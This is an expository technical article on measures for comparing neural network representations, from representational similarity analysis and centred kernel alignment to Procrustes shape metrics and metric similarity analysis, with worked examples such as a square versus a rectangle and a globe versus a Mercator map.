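# Comparing neural network representations beyond second-order isomorphism: shape, intrinsic geometry, topology and dynamics

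## Second-order isomorphism and representational similarity analysis

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through layers of simple units to produce an output. Each unit produces a number, called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form that layer's representation of the input. Researchers often compare networks' representations as well as their outputs, because two networks can produce similar outputs in different ways. They have used these comparisons to study how networks learn, what changes when a network is made wider or deeper, and how networks trained with labels differ from those trained without them. Neuroscientists use largely the same methods to compare a network with a brain, or one brain with another.

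The internal representations of two networks can be "the same" in several senses. The best-established methods check whether the distances between the representations of different inputs follow the same pattern in both networks. Newer methods compare the overall shape of the activations, distances along the surface they form, which inputs are neighbours, or the rule by which activity changes over time. Separately trained networks can therefore become more alike by one of these measures but not by another.

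### Inputs by units

Most of these methods start from a table. A researcher picks N inputs, runs each through the network and writes down the activations of the D units in a chosen layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, define the representation of a layer as the resulting matrix R, with N rows and D columns. Row i holds the activations for input i, and column j holds the activations of unit j across all the inputs. (Where a layer's activations form a grid, as in many image networks, one can string them out into a single long row.)

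Subtracting one such table from another is not a meaningful way to compare two networks on the same inputs, because unit 7 of one network has no particular relation to unit 7 of the other. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of R but leaves the function the network computes unchanged. Training from a different random start can also reorder the columns, and may spread over many units what the other network represents in one. The two tables may also have different numbers of columns.

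This difficulty is worse in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out that comparing activity patterns directly requires specifying which neuron corresponds to which unit of a model, or which voxel (the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures) in one person corresponds to which voxel in another. Finding this mapping is hard and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

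### The shapes of states

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested a way around the problem in *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970), which considered how mental representations could correspond to objects in the world. An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure. A first-order isomorphism would hold between a single object and its representation, so the representation of a square would itself be square in some way. Shepard and Chipman proposed looking instead for a second-order isomorphism, in which the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects. For example, the representations of Colorado and Wyoming would be similar to each other because the states have similar shapes, but neither representation would have to be rectangular.

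In their experiment, people judged how similar US states are in shape, sometimes from the states' names and sometimes from outline drawings. Tversky (1979) reports that the two sets of judgements closely resembled each other. People given only the names had to rely on memory, so their memories, whatever form they take, preserve much of the pattern of similarity among the outlines.

The result does not determine that form, because a picture-like memory of Florida and a list of its features (long, thin, a panhandle) could produce the same judgements. This makes it easier to compare two very different systems, but harder to learn how either of them works.

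### From states to networks

The idea reached neural networks partly through a philosophical debate. Paul Churchland had suggested that a network captures meaning by placing similar concepts close together in its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two such spaces are comparable only if they have the same dimensions, and that deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the original problem of comparing meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match, because two networks represent things in the same way if the points in their spaces have the same relative distances. One can measure this similarity by computing the distances between points in each network and correlating the two sets.

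They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings at a range of wavelengths, which the researchers encoded in four ways. Three codings represented the readings as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity over a row of units. The fourth, "sequential" coding replaced the readings with the sample's serial number in a list that happened to run in order of colour. Correlations between five networks with the same coding but different random starting weights were always above 0.87. Correlations across the three codings based on the readings stayed above 0.8, and those between these codings and the sequential one were somewhat lower.

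The 0.8 is less impressive because those three codings already resembled one another at the input (a correlation of nearly 1 between decimals and bumps, and about 0.6 between binary and either). The sequential coding, almost uncorrelated with the rest, is the harder test. In a second experiment, networks trained on the decimal and sequential codings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with each other, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. The number of hidden units hardly mattered. Networks with three to ten hidden units, all trained on decimals, had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another, while their distances correlated only 0.23 with the distances among the raw inputs, so the hidden layers were not just copying the input. But all of these networks learned the same five labels, which by itself pulls samples of one colour together and presumably accounts for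 a good part of the agreement.

A decade later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the same idea into a general method for neuroscience. They called the table of pairwise dissimilarities a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. To demonstrate the method, they compared brain scans from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with computational models ranging from simple to complex, without mapping voxels to model units.

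### How RSA and CKA work

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) goes as follows.

1. Present the same N inputs to both systems and record the two matrices. The rows must correspond; the columns need not, and their number can differ.
2. Within each system, compute a dissimilarity for every pair of rows. This gives N(N−1)/2 numbers per system. Euclidean distance is the simplest choice. Another common one is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two rows.
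3. Put the two lists of dissimilarities side by side and correlate them. Pearson's correlation takes the sizes of the dissimilarities into account, and a rank correlation such as Spearman's only their order.
4. Check the result against chance. The textbook significance test for a correlation does not apply here, since every input contributes to N−1 of the dissimilarities and they are therefore not independent. The usual remedy is to shuffle the labels of the inputs in one system many times and see how often the shuffled score comes out as high as the real one.

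Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a comparison of the same kind, with inner products in place of distances. The inner product of two rows is what one gets by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results. For the linear version of CKA, first subtract from each column its mean over the inputs (this is the centring). Then make an N-by-N table K of the inner products between rows in one network, and a table L for the other, and compute

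CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every cell of the table, including the diagonal. The score lies between 0 and 1. Other versions of CKA use a nonlinear similarity function where this one uses the inner product. The kinship with RSA is close, since the squared distance between inputs i and j is just Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Anyone who has the table of inner products can work out the distances, and with centring the reverse holds too.

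### A square and a rectangle

Two networks with two units each receive the same four inputs, A to D, which form six pairs. In the first network, the activations sit at the corners of a square: A at (−1, −1), B at (1, −1), C at (1, 1) and D at (−1, 1). In the second network, the first unit's activations are twice as large, so the corners form a rectangle: A at (−2, −1), B at (2, −1), C at (2, 1) and D at (−2, 1).

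| Pair | Distance in the square | Distance in the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 4 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 |
| C–D | 2 | 4 |
| D–A | 2 | 2 |
| A–C | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| B–D | 2.83 | 4.47 |

The mean distance is 2.28 in the square and 3.49 in the rectangle. The deviations from those means, multiplied pair by pair, add up to 1.63. The squared deviations add up to 0.92 for the square and 6.89 for the rectangle. The RSA score is the Pearson correlation, 1.63 / √(0.92 × 6.89), or about 0.65.

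For CKA, the columns already average zero, so centring changes nothing. The inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 2, 0, −2 and 0 in the square, and 5, −3, −5 and 3 in the rectangle. Multiplying the corresponding values and adding the results gives 20. The other three rows also give 20 each, for a total of 80. The squared inner products sum to 32 for the square and 272 for the rectangle, so CKA is 80 / √(32 × 272), or about 0.86.

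The same two shapes therefore score 0.65 or 0.86, depending on the measure. Part of the gap comes from the diagonal of the CKA tables, where each input is compared with itself and both tables hold large positive numbers. Without the diagonal, the same formula gives 0.76. RSA scores also depend on the choice of correlation and distance. Spearman's correlation on the six distances above is 0.87, and Pearson's on their squares is 0.69.

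If we keep stretching the rectangle, the distance between A and D in the second network becomes very small relative to the distance between A and B, but the Pearson score falls only towards 0.5 and linear CKA only towards 0.71. Comparing a square with something very close to a line therefore gives a CKA of about 0.7, which may sound like substantial agreement. These scores are hard to interpret without some idea of what a poor match would score on the same inputs.

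### Invariance, and what a zero implies

A measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if applying them to the representations leaves its score unchanged. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, this means m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for any transformations φ and φ′ in the group. They list six groups that matter in practice. Permutations reorder the units. Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the whole set of points (R becomes RQ, with QᵀQ = I), and permutations are a special case. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by one positive number, and translation adds the same vector to every row. Invertible linear transformations (R becomes RA) can stretch and shear as well as rotate, and affine transformations also add a translation.

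Reordering, rotating, reflecting or translating the points does not change the Euclidean distances between them. Scaling multiplies all the distances by the same factor, which the correlation removes. RSA with Euclidean distances is therefore invariant to all these transformations, and so is linear CKA. Neither is invariant to stretching along one direction, as the rectangle shows.

For RSA, though, whether a rotation changes the score depends on the dissimilarity. If step 2 uses the correlation between rows, a rotation can change the score, because correlation subtracts each row's average over the units, and that average depends on which directions the units represent. In the square, the method fails because both units have the value 1 at C, and correlation is undefined for a row whose values are all the same.

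Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a measure should ignore. The rectangle is the square with one unit doubled, and a following linear layer could undo the doubling. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued on these grounds that a measure should be invariant to every invertible linear transformation. Mean canonical correlation has this invariance, so it gives the square and the rectangle a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA to the comparison of neural networks, objected that such transformations affect training, and that when units outnumber inputs, the invariance makes any two representations of full rank count as equivalent. The second objection seems hard to answer for modern networks, whose layers often have thousands of units. Even invariance to rotation can be too much. Some word embeddings have axes with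 fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and rotating the embeddings removes the meanings that make them interpretable.

Interpreting a score requires knowing what data the measure uses, which changes do not affect it, and what a distance of zero implies. RSA and CKA use activations for a shared set of inputs, paired row by row, and do not use the networks' weights or outputs. The changes just described do not affect either measure.

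Subtracting a similarity from 1 turns it into a distance. Invariance guarantees that representations which differ only by an ignored change are at distance zero, but representations at distance zero can also differ in other ways. Suppose three inputs lie at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another in one network and at 4, 5 and 6 in another. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is exactly 1, so the RSA distance is zero, yet the triangle in the first network has a right angle and the one in the second does not. Perfect Pearson correlation requires only that one list be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. With a rank correlation, an RSA distance of zero implies only that the two lists have the same order.

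Linear CKA is stricter here, reaching 1 only when the two centred tables are proportional, which means that one set of points is a rotated or reflected, rescaled and shifted copy of the other. The two triangles score 0.996. Procrustes distance tests for such a match more directly, by rotating one set of points onto the other and measuring the remaining difference. With either measure, a perfect match applies only to the inputs included in the comparison.

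### What RSA leaves out

Some things cannot show up in an RSA score however good the data, because the dissimilarity matrix has no place for them.

An RDM abstracts from the roles of individual neurons, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) put it in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. In the original square, each unit has the value 1 or −1 for every input. After the square is turned by 45 degrees, each unit is strongly active for two opposite corners, with opposite signs, and silent for the other two. No correlation between a unit of the turned network and a unit of the original is stronger than 0.71, positive or negative, yet all six distances are the same and RSA gives a perfect score. RSA was designed to ignore the identity of the units, which makes it possible to compare a network with a brain. But a researcher cannot learn from the RDM which unit to switch off, or whether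 one unit does a job that the other network shares among hundreds. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that comparisons by RSA can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

RSA also ignores the order of states in time. Suppose that A, B, C and D are successive states of a network whose activity unfolds without external input, and that a second network goes through a matching series. RSA treats the four states as four separate items. Reordering the states in both matrices as A, C, B, D leaves the distance between each pair unchanged in both networks, so the correlation doesn't change either. The score therefore contains no information about which state follows which, or about the rule that takes the network from one state to the next.

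RSA with Euclidean distances also doesn't measure how far apart inputs are along the path their activations follow. For example, the activations for a series of images of a slowly turning object might trace out a horseshoe. The first and last images would be close together in a straight line across the gap but far apart along the curve. Euclidean distances are part of extrinsic geometry because they are measured straight through activation space, whether or not any input could produce the activations in between. With more images from the middle of the turn, one could reconstruct the curve from the short distances between neighboring images. RSA doesn't do this, and its correlation includes the distance across the gap as one more distance alongside the short ones.

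## Procrustes distance and other shape metrics

Shape metrics also use straight-line distances in activation space, so they too would treat the two ends of the horseshoe as close together. They rotate one network's points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measure the gaps that remain, whereas RSA correlates two lists of distances.

The statistician David Kendall defined the shape of a set of labelled points as what remains after ignoring their position, rotation and overall size. In a neural network, the points are activations, each labelled by the input that produced it. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, also ignore reflections, because swapping two units reflects the activation space. Procrustes distance keeps the overall size of the activations, although an angular version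 removes it.

### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y be the activation tables of two networks with the same number of units, with each column's mean subtracted, and let ‖X‖² be the sum of the squared entries of X. Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q (rotations and reflections). This minimization has an exact solution, so no search over Q is needed. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) credits the solution to Schönemann.

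1. Expand the square: ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ), where Tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible.
2. Factor XᵀY as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on (the singular values), none of them negative.
3. Substitute this into the trace and move U to the end, which leaves the trace unchanged. The result is Tr(SZ), with Z = VᵀQU. Z is orthogonal too, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives Q = VUᵀ.
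4. The trace is then the sum of the singular values, and the squared Procrustes distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

The angular version uses the same Q. Its cosine is Σσᵢ / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖), so multiplying all of a network's activations by a positive number does not change the angle.

For the square and the rectangle of the previous section, ‖X‖² is 8 and ‖Y‖² is 20. XᵀY has 8 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so these are the singular values and no rotation improves the fit. The squared distance is 8 + 20 − 24 = 4, which matches the sum of squared distances between corners, since each of the square's four corners lies 1 away from its counterpart. The angle has a cosine of 12 / √160, or 0.949, so it is about 18 degrees. Stretching the rectangle further raises the angle towards 45 degrees, half the maximum of 90.

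### The same distances, with different weights

If the Procrustes distance between two networks is zero, their sets of points differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection, so all pairwise Euclidean distances are the same in both.

The reverse also holds. Suppose that all the distances agree. From the squared distances one can recover the inner products of the centred rows: subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the overall mean, and multiply by −½. The two networks therefore have the same inner products, and the map that takes each row of Y to the matching row of X preserves every length and angle. Such a map is a rotation or reflection, so the Procrustes distance is zero. (If one network has fewer units, one can add columns of zeros to its table.)

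Procrustes distance therefore uses the same information as RSA with Euclidean distances and does not go beyond second-order isomorphism, but it is a stricter test. The triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 4, 5, 6 had an RSA distance of zero, whereas their Procrustes distance is about 1.02 and the angle between them is about 3.5 degrees.

Harvey and colleagues prove a more general link. Let K and L be the two networks' centred tables of inner products, which CKA also uses. Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between K and L, a quantity from quantum information theory, whose square is

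Tr K + Tr L − 2 Tr[(K^½ L K^½)^½]

where the square root of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue by its square root. For the square, K has two nonzero eigenvalues, 4 and 4. For the rectangle, L has 16 and 4, in the same two directions. The last trace is then √(4 × 16) + √(4 × 4) = 12, and the formula gives 8 + 20 − 24 = 4 again, without any search for a rotation. It also works when the networks have different numbers of units. So a researcher who aligns two sets of units and one who compares tables of inputs can arrive at exactly the same number.

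CKA gives a different score from the same K and L. The shape measure adds the singular values of XᵀY, here 8 + 4, while CKA adds their squares, 64 + 16, and each then divides the sum by its own measure of size. Squaring gives more influence to the directions in which activity varies most. Comparing the square with the rectangle gives 0.95 on the shape measure and 0.86 on CKA. Harvey and colleagues found the two measures so loosely related that they do not expect them to be interchangeable in practice.

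### A family of metrics

Procrustes distance is one of a large family of shape metrics. Williams and colleagues define a metric in this family by choosing how to preprocess the activations and which transformations to allow when aligning them. The allowed transformations must preserve distances and form a group, meaning that the inverse of any allowed transformation and the combination of any two are also allowed.

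One of their preprocessing steps is partial whitening. Whitening rescales a representation so that its activity varies equally in every direction, which removes any stretching or shearing. The partial version replaces a centred table X by

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^−½)

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 nothing changes, and the rotation that follows gives the ordinary shape distance. At α = 0 the whitening is complete, and the angle becomes the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. Between the square and the rectangle, the angle is 18 degrees at α = 1, about 14 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 0.

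For intermediate values of α, the distance depends on the overall size of the activations, because the first part of the formula grows with that size and the second does not. Multiplying every activation in both networks by ten would bring the 14 degrees back to almost 18. The same α can therefore have different effects in two layers, unless one first scales their activations to a fixed overall size.

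Image networks raise another question about which transformations to allow. Each channel in a convolutional layer holds a grid of activations corresponding to positions in the image. If a researcher flattens the channels and positions into one vector, rotations can mix positions as well as channels, so a grid with scrambled positions counts as equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues instead allow rotations among channels but only shifts across positions. The best shifts were usually close to zero, so researchers can often omit them, which greatly reduces computation.

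### Why the triangle inequality matters

A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if going from X to Y by way of Z is never shorter than going directly. Shape metrics satisfy it because aligning Y with Z and then Z with X gives an allowed alignment of Y with X, so the best direct alignment is at least as good.

Researchers who group many networks by similarity rely on this property because it means that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other. Some common measures lack it, including 1 minus the cosine of the shape angle. For example, the first rectangle is 18.4 degrees from both the square and a second rectangle whose length is seven times its width. The square and the second rectangle are 36.9 degrees apart, so the angles add up exactly. With 1 minus the cosine, the two smaller distances are about 0.05 each, but the largest is 0.2, about twice their sum.

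Williams and colleagues checked how often the triangle inequality fails in real data, using recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and layers from 2,000 image networks with different architectures. With 1 minus the cosine, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were involved in at least one violation, as were 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks at the first layer. A standard version of RSA, with Spearman's correlation, had violations in 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. The usual remedy is to take the arccosine of the score, which also turns CKA into a proper metric. On the brain data, hierarchical clustering with 1 minus the cosine and with the angle gave trees that were about 85% similar, so the choice had a modest effect on the groups.

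With a proper metric, they could also place each network as a point in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions while distorting most distances by no more than 5 to 10%. Related brain regions lay near one another. For the image networks, a network's position predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer, which had the same architecture in every network.

A distance can satisfy the triangle inequality without being useful. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, give the example of a distance that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others, which cannot distinguish slightly different representations from completely different ones. They therefore also require that the distance between two representations can be divided into shorter steps along a path. The angular metrics meet this requirement.

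### What a linear decoder can read out

A shape distance describes how points are arranged, but researchers often want to know what later layers could do with them. A linear decoder, which multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and sums the results, is a simple stand-in for a later layer. If two representations have exactly the same shape and size, a decoder that works on one will work equally well on the other once its weights are rotated to match.

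In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) study imperfect matches. They assign a random target number to every input, find the best decoder for each network under a penalty on large weights, and compare the two decoders' outputs. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the average squared difference between the outputs over many sets of targets equals the sum of the squared entries of K − L, after a rescaling that depends on the penalty. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the outputs, scaled so that perfect agreement is 1.

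Procrustes distance puts limits on this difference. Write P for the Procrustes distance and E for the average squared difference in readout. If one scales both representations so that K and L each have a trace of 1, then

P⁴ / R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

where R is the participation ratio of K − L, a measure of how many directions the difference between the networks is spread over. It is the squared sum of the absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and under this scaling it is at least 2. The square and rectangle have P² = 0.103 and R = 2, so E must lie between 0.005 and 0.20. It is in fact 0.18, near the upper limit.

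A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average difference in readout. The reverse holds only when R is small. Suppose each network spreads its activity evenly over 50 directions, and the two sets of directions are orthogonal to each other. P² is then 2, the largest value possible, but R is 100 and E is only 0.04. E is small because each readout has an average squared size of 0.02, even though the two readouts are unrelated (their CKA is zero). A small difference in readout is good evidence of agreement only if the readouts themselves are not small.

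The random targets are a further limitation because two photographs of the same dog get unrelated targets, whereas most real tasks would give them the same one. Two networks could also have similar readouts on average but differ on a distinction that matters for a particular task. Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the targets on which the decoders agree most and least, and a researcher interested in a specific task can use that task's targets instead.

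### From rotations to single units

These measures range from those that allow any invertible linear map, through those that allow only rotations and reflections, to those that allow only a reordering of the units. A measure that allows fewer changes detects more differences. The table gives squared distances from the original square to the rectangle and to the square rotated by 45 degrees, after the best alignment of each kind. For linear maps, this is the distance that remains after full whitening.

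| Permitted change | Square and rectangle | Square and turned square |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation or reflection | 4 | 0 |
| Reordering of units | 4 | 4.69 |

Measured unit by unit, the turned square is further from the original than the rectangle is, although it has exactly the same shape.

Matching units one to one requires two networks of the same size. Khosla and Williams (2023) remove this restriction in *Soft Matching Distance*. They treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to all the inputs (its tuning curve), and they give each network a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units. They then move the weight from one network's units to the other's, and a unit can split its weight among several partners. Each move contributes the amount of weight moved times the squared distance between the two units' tuning curves. The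 soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. If a large network consists of two copies of every unit in a small one, the distance is zero. When both networks have D units, the soft matching distance equals the one-to-one distance divided by √D.

A simpler approach is to match each unit in one network with its most similar unit in the other and average the correlations, but this tends to make a wide network look similar to every other network. Khosla and Williams give an example of two three-unit networks that have a similarity of 0 to each other, but each have a similarity of 1 to a third network of six units. If the third network consists of copies of the units in the other two, soft matching gives each of them a similarity of 0.5 to it, because half of the matching weight has to go to units that do not match.

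Using their metric, Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of single units is preserved above chance in biological networks and in deep layers of artificial ones. Separately trained networks thus share some single-unit tuning, which neither RSA nor Procrustes distance can detect. However, tuning can be preserved above chance even if most units have no close counterpart.

### Noisy responses and small samples

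So far each input has produced one fixed set of activations. Brains, and some artificial networks, respond differently each time they receive the same input. Averaging over repetitions removes this noise, but two systems may differ partly in their noise. Duong and colleagues developed stochastic shape metrics, which compare the whole distribution of responses to each input, using a single rotation for all inputs. In one version, if the responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance for each input is the squared distance between the two average responses plus the squared Bures distance between the two noise covariances. Suppose two networks produce the square on average, with independent noise in each unit. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the first unit of the second network and 1 in every other unit. Procrustes distance between the averages is zero, while the stochastic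 version gives a squared distance of 1 for each input.

Even without noise, comparing networks on too few inputs can make unrelated ones look alike. For example, two networks with thousands of units and unrelated random activations might be compared on only ten inputs. Random points in so many dimensions are all roughly the same distance from one another, so the ten points form nearly the same shape in both networks, and a rotation can align them almost perfectly. This similarity would disappear with a large enough sample of inputs.

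Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyse this bias in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. The standard estimate tends to be too small, especially when the networks are truly far apart, because the rotation overfits the sample. For a fixed number of units, the upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the bound takes about four times as many inputs. Doubling the number of units requires up to four times as many inputs to keep the same bound, and at least twice as many in the worst case they construct. Williams and colleagues had already observed that measures allowing more flexible alignments need more inputs to give stable estimates.

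Pospisil and colleagues' correction avoids fitting a rotation. The hard part is estimating the sum of the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of a related matrix. Pospisil and colleagues can estimate sums of powers of those eigenvalues without bias, and they combine these to approximate the sum of the square roots. A researcher sets a limit on the remaining bias, but a tighter limit makes the estimate more variable.

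They tested this on recordings from the visual cortex of mice viewing about 2,800 natural images, comparing groups of 40 neurons from the same animal. To create a case with a true similarity of 0, they gave the two groups different images. The corrected estimate was near 0, while the standard one was too high. When the true similarity was 1, the standard estimate did better, and the corrected estimate's confidence interval covered almost the whole range. For the actual similarity between groups, the results from 400 images were inconclusive. With all the images, the similarity most likely lay between 0.25 and 0.75.

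This bias is easier to avoid in artificial networks, because researchers can usually run as many inputs as they need. But Pospisil and colleagues found the same bias between two image classifiers when they used small samples, and its size depended on the activity's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions it spread over. Researchers comparing many networks could therefore mistake a difference in dimensionality for a difference in similarity, unless they use enough inputs or correct for the bias.

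## Intrinsic geometry, or distances measured along the manifold

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all rely on straight lines through activation space. Bending a representation without stretching it can therefore change their scores.

Bending a sheet of paper into a half-pipe brings its left and right edges closer together in space. This changes the sheet's extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry, which consists of the lengths and angles measured on the paper itself.

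A network's activations can also form a sheet. If images vary in only two ways, such as the angle of an object and the brightness of the light, their activations normally lie on a two-dimensional surface, however many units the layer has. A manifold is a surface like this, or its equivalent in any number of dimensions. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) argues that intrinsic geometry is a better guide to a network's computation than extrinsic geometry.

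They use a flat sheet and a rolled one to show that the Procrustes distance between two networks can be large even when their intrinsic geometry is the same. The inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One network represents them as a flat sheet, (kπx₁, x₂, 0), and the other rolls the same sheet k times around a cylinder, (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). Every path drawn on the sheet has the same length in both networks. Their Procrustes distance, in a version that also allows rescaling and runs from 0 to 1, is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), which is 0.80 for one turn and 0.99 for five.

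### The pullback metric

To measure lengths along the surface, we need to know how far the activations move when the input changes slightly. If m coordinates describe the inputs and the layer has n units, the Jacobian J is an n × m matrix whose entries are the rates at which each unit's activation changes with each input coordinate.

1. A small change v in the input moves the activations by approximately Jv.
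2. The squared length of that move is (Jv)ᵀ(Jv), which equals vᵀJᵀJv.
3. The m-by-m matrix G = JᵀJ therefore gives the length of every small step away from this input. Its diagonal entries are the squared rates of movement along each coordinate, and the other entries determine the angles between those movements.
4. The length of a longer path is the sum of √(vᵀGv) over its small steps. The intrinsic distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them.

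G is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in activation space back to the inputs. For the flat sheet, the columns of J are (kπ, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so G has (kπ)² and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the cylinder, the columns are (−kπ sin kπx₁, kπ cos kπx₁, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Since sin² + cos² = 1, G is the same. Rotating the activations by Q also leaves G unchanged, because (QJ)ᵀQJ = JᵀQᵀQJ = G.

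G can show where a network has stretched its inputs. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a network with three hidden units to output 1 for points on one half of a circle and −1 for points on the other half. The angle around the circle is the only input coordinate, so G is a single number at each point. In the trained network, but not the untrained one, G was large near the two boundaries between the classes, where a small change in angle has to switch the output.

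### Metric similarity analysis

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares the pullback metrics G and G′ of two networks at the same input. The ratio vᵀGv / vᵀG′v says how much further a small step v moves the activations in one network than in the other, with both lengths squared. As v turns through every direction, the ratio varies between a smallest value λmin and a largest value λmax. These are the extreme generalised eigenvalues of the pair, which are the values of λ that solve Gv = λG′v. The spectral ratio distance is then

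1 − √(λmin / λmax)

The distance is 0 if the two networks stretch space in the same proportions in all directions, and it approaches 1 as the proportions diverge. MSA averages this distance over the input manifold, weighting each region by its size. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino assume that this weight matches how densely the data cover the region. The average satisfies the triangle inequality and does not depend on the coordinates used for the inputs. For example, measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians changes G and G′ in the same way, so the eigenvalues stay the same.

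Suppose one network reproduces a flat sheet and another doubles its first axis. G′ is the identity matrix and G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 at every input, and the MSA distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. Stretching the axis a hundredfold raises the distance to 0.99, whereas linear CKA between the square and an ever longer rectangle never falls below 0.71. Doubling both axes gives eigenvalues of 4 and 4 and a distance of zero.

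CKA can avoid relying on long straight-line distances by using a Gaussian similarity function narrow enough that only close neighbours count. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that with dense sampling this version also becomes an average over the pullback metrics, but the average depends on the determinant of (G + G′)/2, which mixes up size and direction. For example, doubling one axis of a sheet and halving the other gives a CKA of 0.8 with the original, and so does doubling both axes. MSA gives a distance of 0.75 for the first change and 0 for the second.

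### A globe and its map

The spectral ratio distance is zero whenever λmin equals λmax, which means that one network's metric is a positive multiple of the other's. The multiple may differ from one input to the next, and MSA never compares these multiples. The distance between a globe and a Mercator map is therefore zero, even though Greenland looks about as large as Africa on the map.

Let the inputs be places on Earth, with longitude and latitude θ as coordinates. One network represents each place as a point on a globe of radius 1, and the other as a point on the map. (The poles have to be left out, since the map stretches them to infinity.)

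On the globe, circles of latitude shrink towards the poles, so a small change in longitude at latitude θ covers cos θ times the distance it covers at the equator. A small change in latitude covers the same distance everywhere. G therefore has cos²θ and 1 on its diagonal. On the map, a change in longitude covers the same distance at every latitude, and Mercator's projection stretches the north–south direction by 1/cos θ to compensate, so G′ has 1 and 1/cos²θ on its diagonal. Dividing G by cos²θ gives G′. Both eigenvalues are therefore cos²θ, so the spectral ratio distance is zero everywhere, and so is the MSA distance.

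The intrinsic distances, however, differ greatly. Two places on the equator separated by 180° of longitude are about 20,000 km apart on the globe, while two places on the 60th parallel with the same separation in longitude are only about 6,700 km apart, by a route close to the pole. On the map, both pairs are the same distance apart. Curvature is also part of intrinsic geometry, and the globe is curved while the map is flat.

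This calculation is consistent with Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's appendix, where they describe MSA as a pseudodistance because two different metrics can be at distance zero. It becomes a true distance only on a quotient space, where all the metrics at distance zero from one another count as one item, so the globe and the map are the same item. Their proof covers any rescaling that varies with the input. They present this as an extension of the natural requirement that multiplying all activations by one number shouldn't matter, but it seems a much larger concession. A zero MSA distance means that small shapes have the same angles in both networks, but not that distances along the manifold agree.

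A one-dimensional manifold has only one eigenvalue, so λmin equals λmax and the distance between any two networks is zero. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that MSA is uninformative in this case. It could not distinguish a horseshoe of activations from a straight line, or the trained circle classifier from the untrained one, even though the effect of training is clearly visible in G itself.

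A researcher who cares about these differences can average another distance, such as the affine-invariant distance, instead of the spectral ratio. It squares the natural logarithm of each eigenvalue, adds the squares and takes the square root. Between the globe and the map, it is zero at the equator and 1.96 at 60 degrees. Its drawbacks are that it has no upper limit and that it changes when one network's activations are larger overall.

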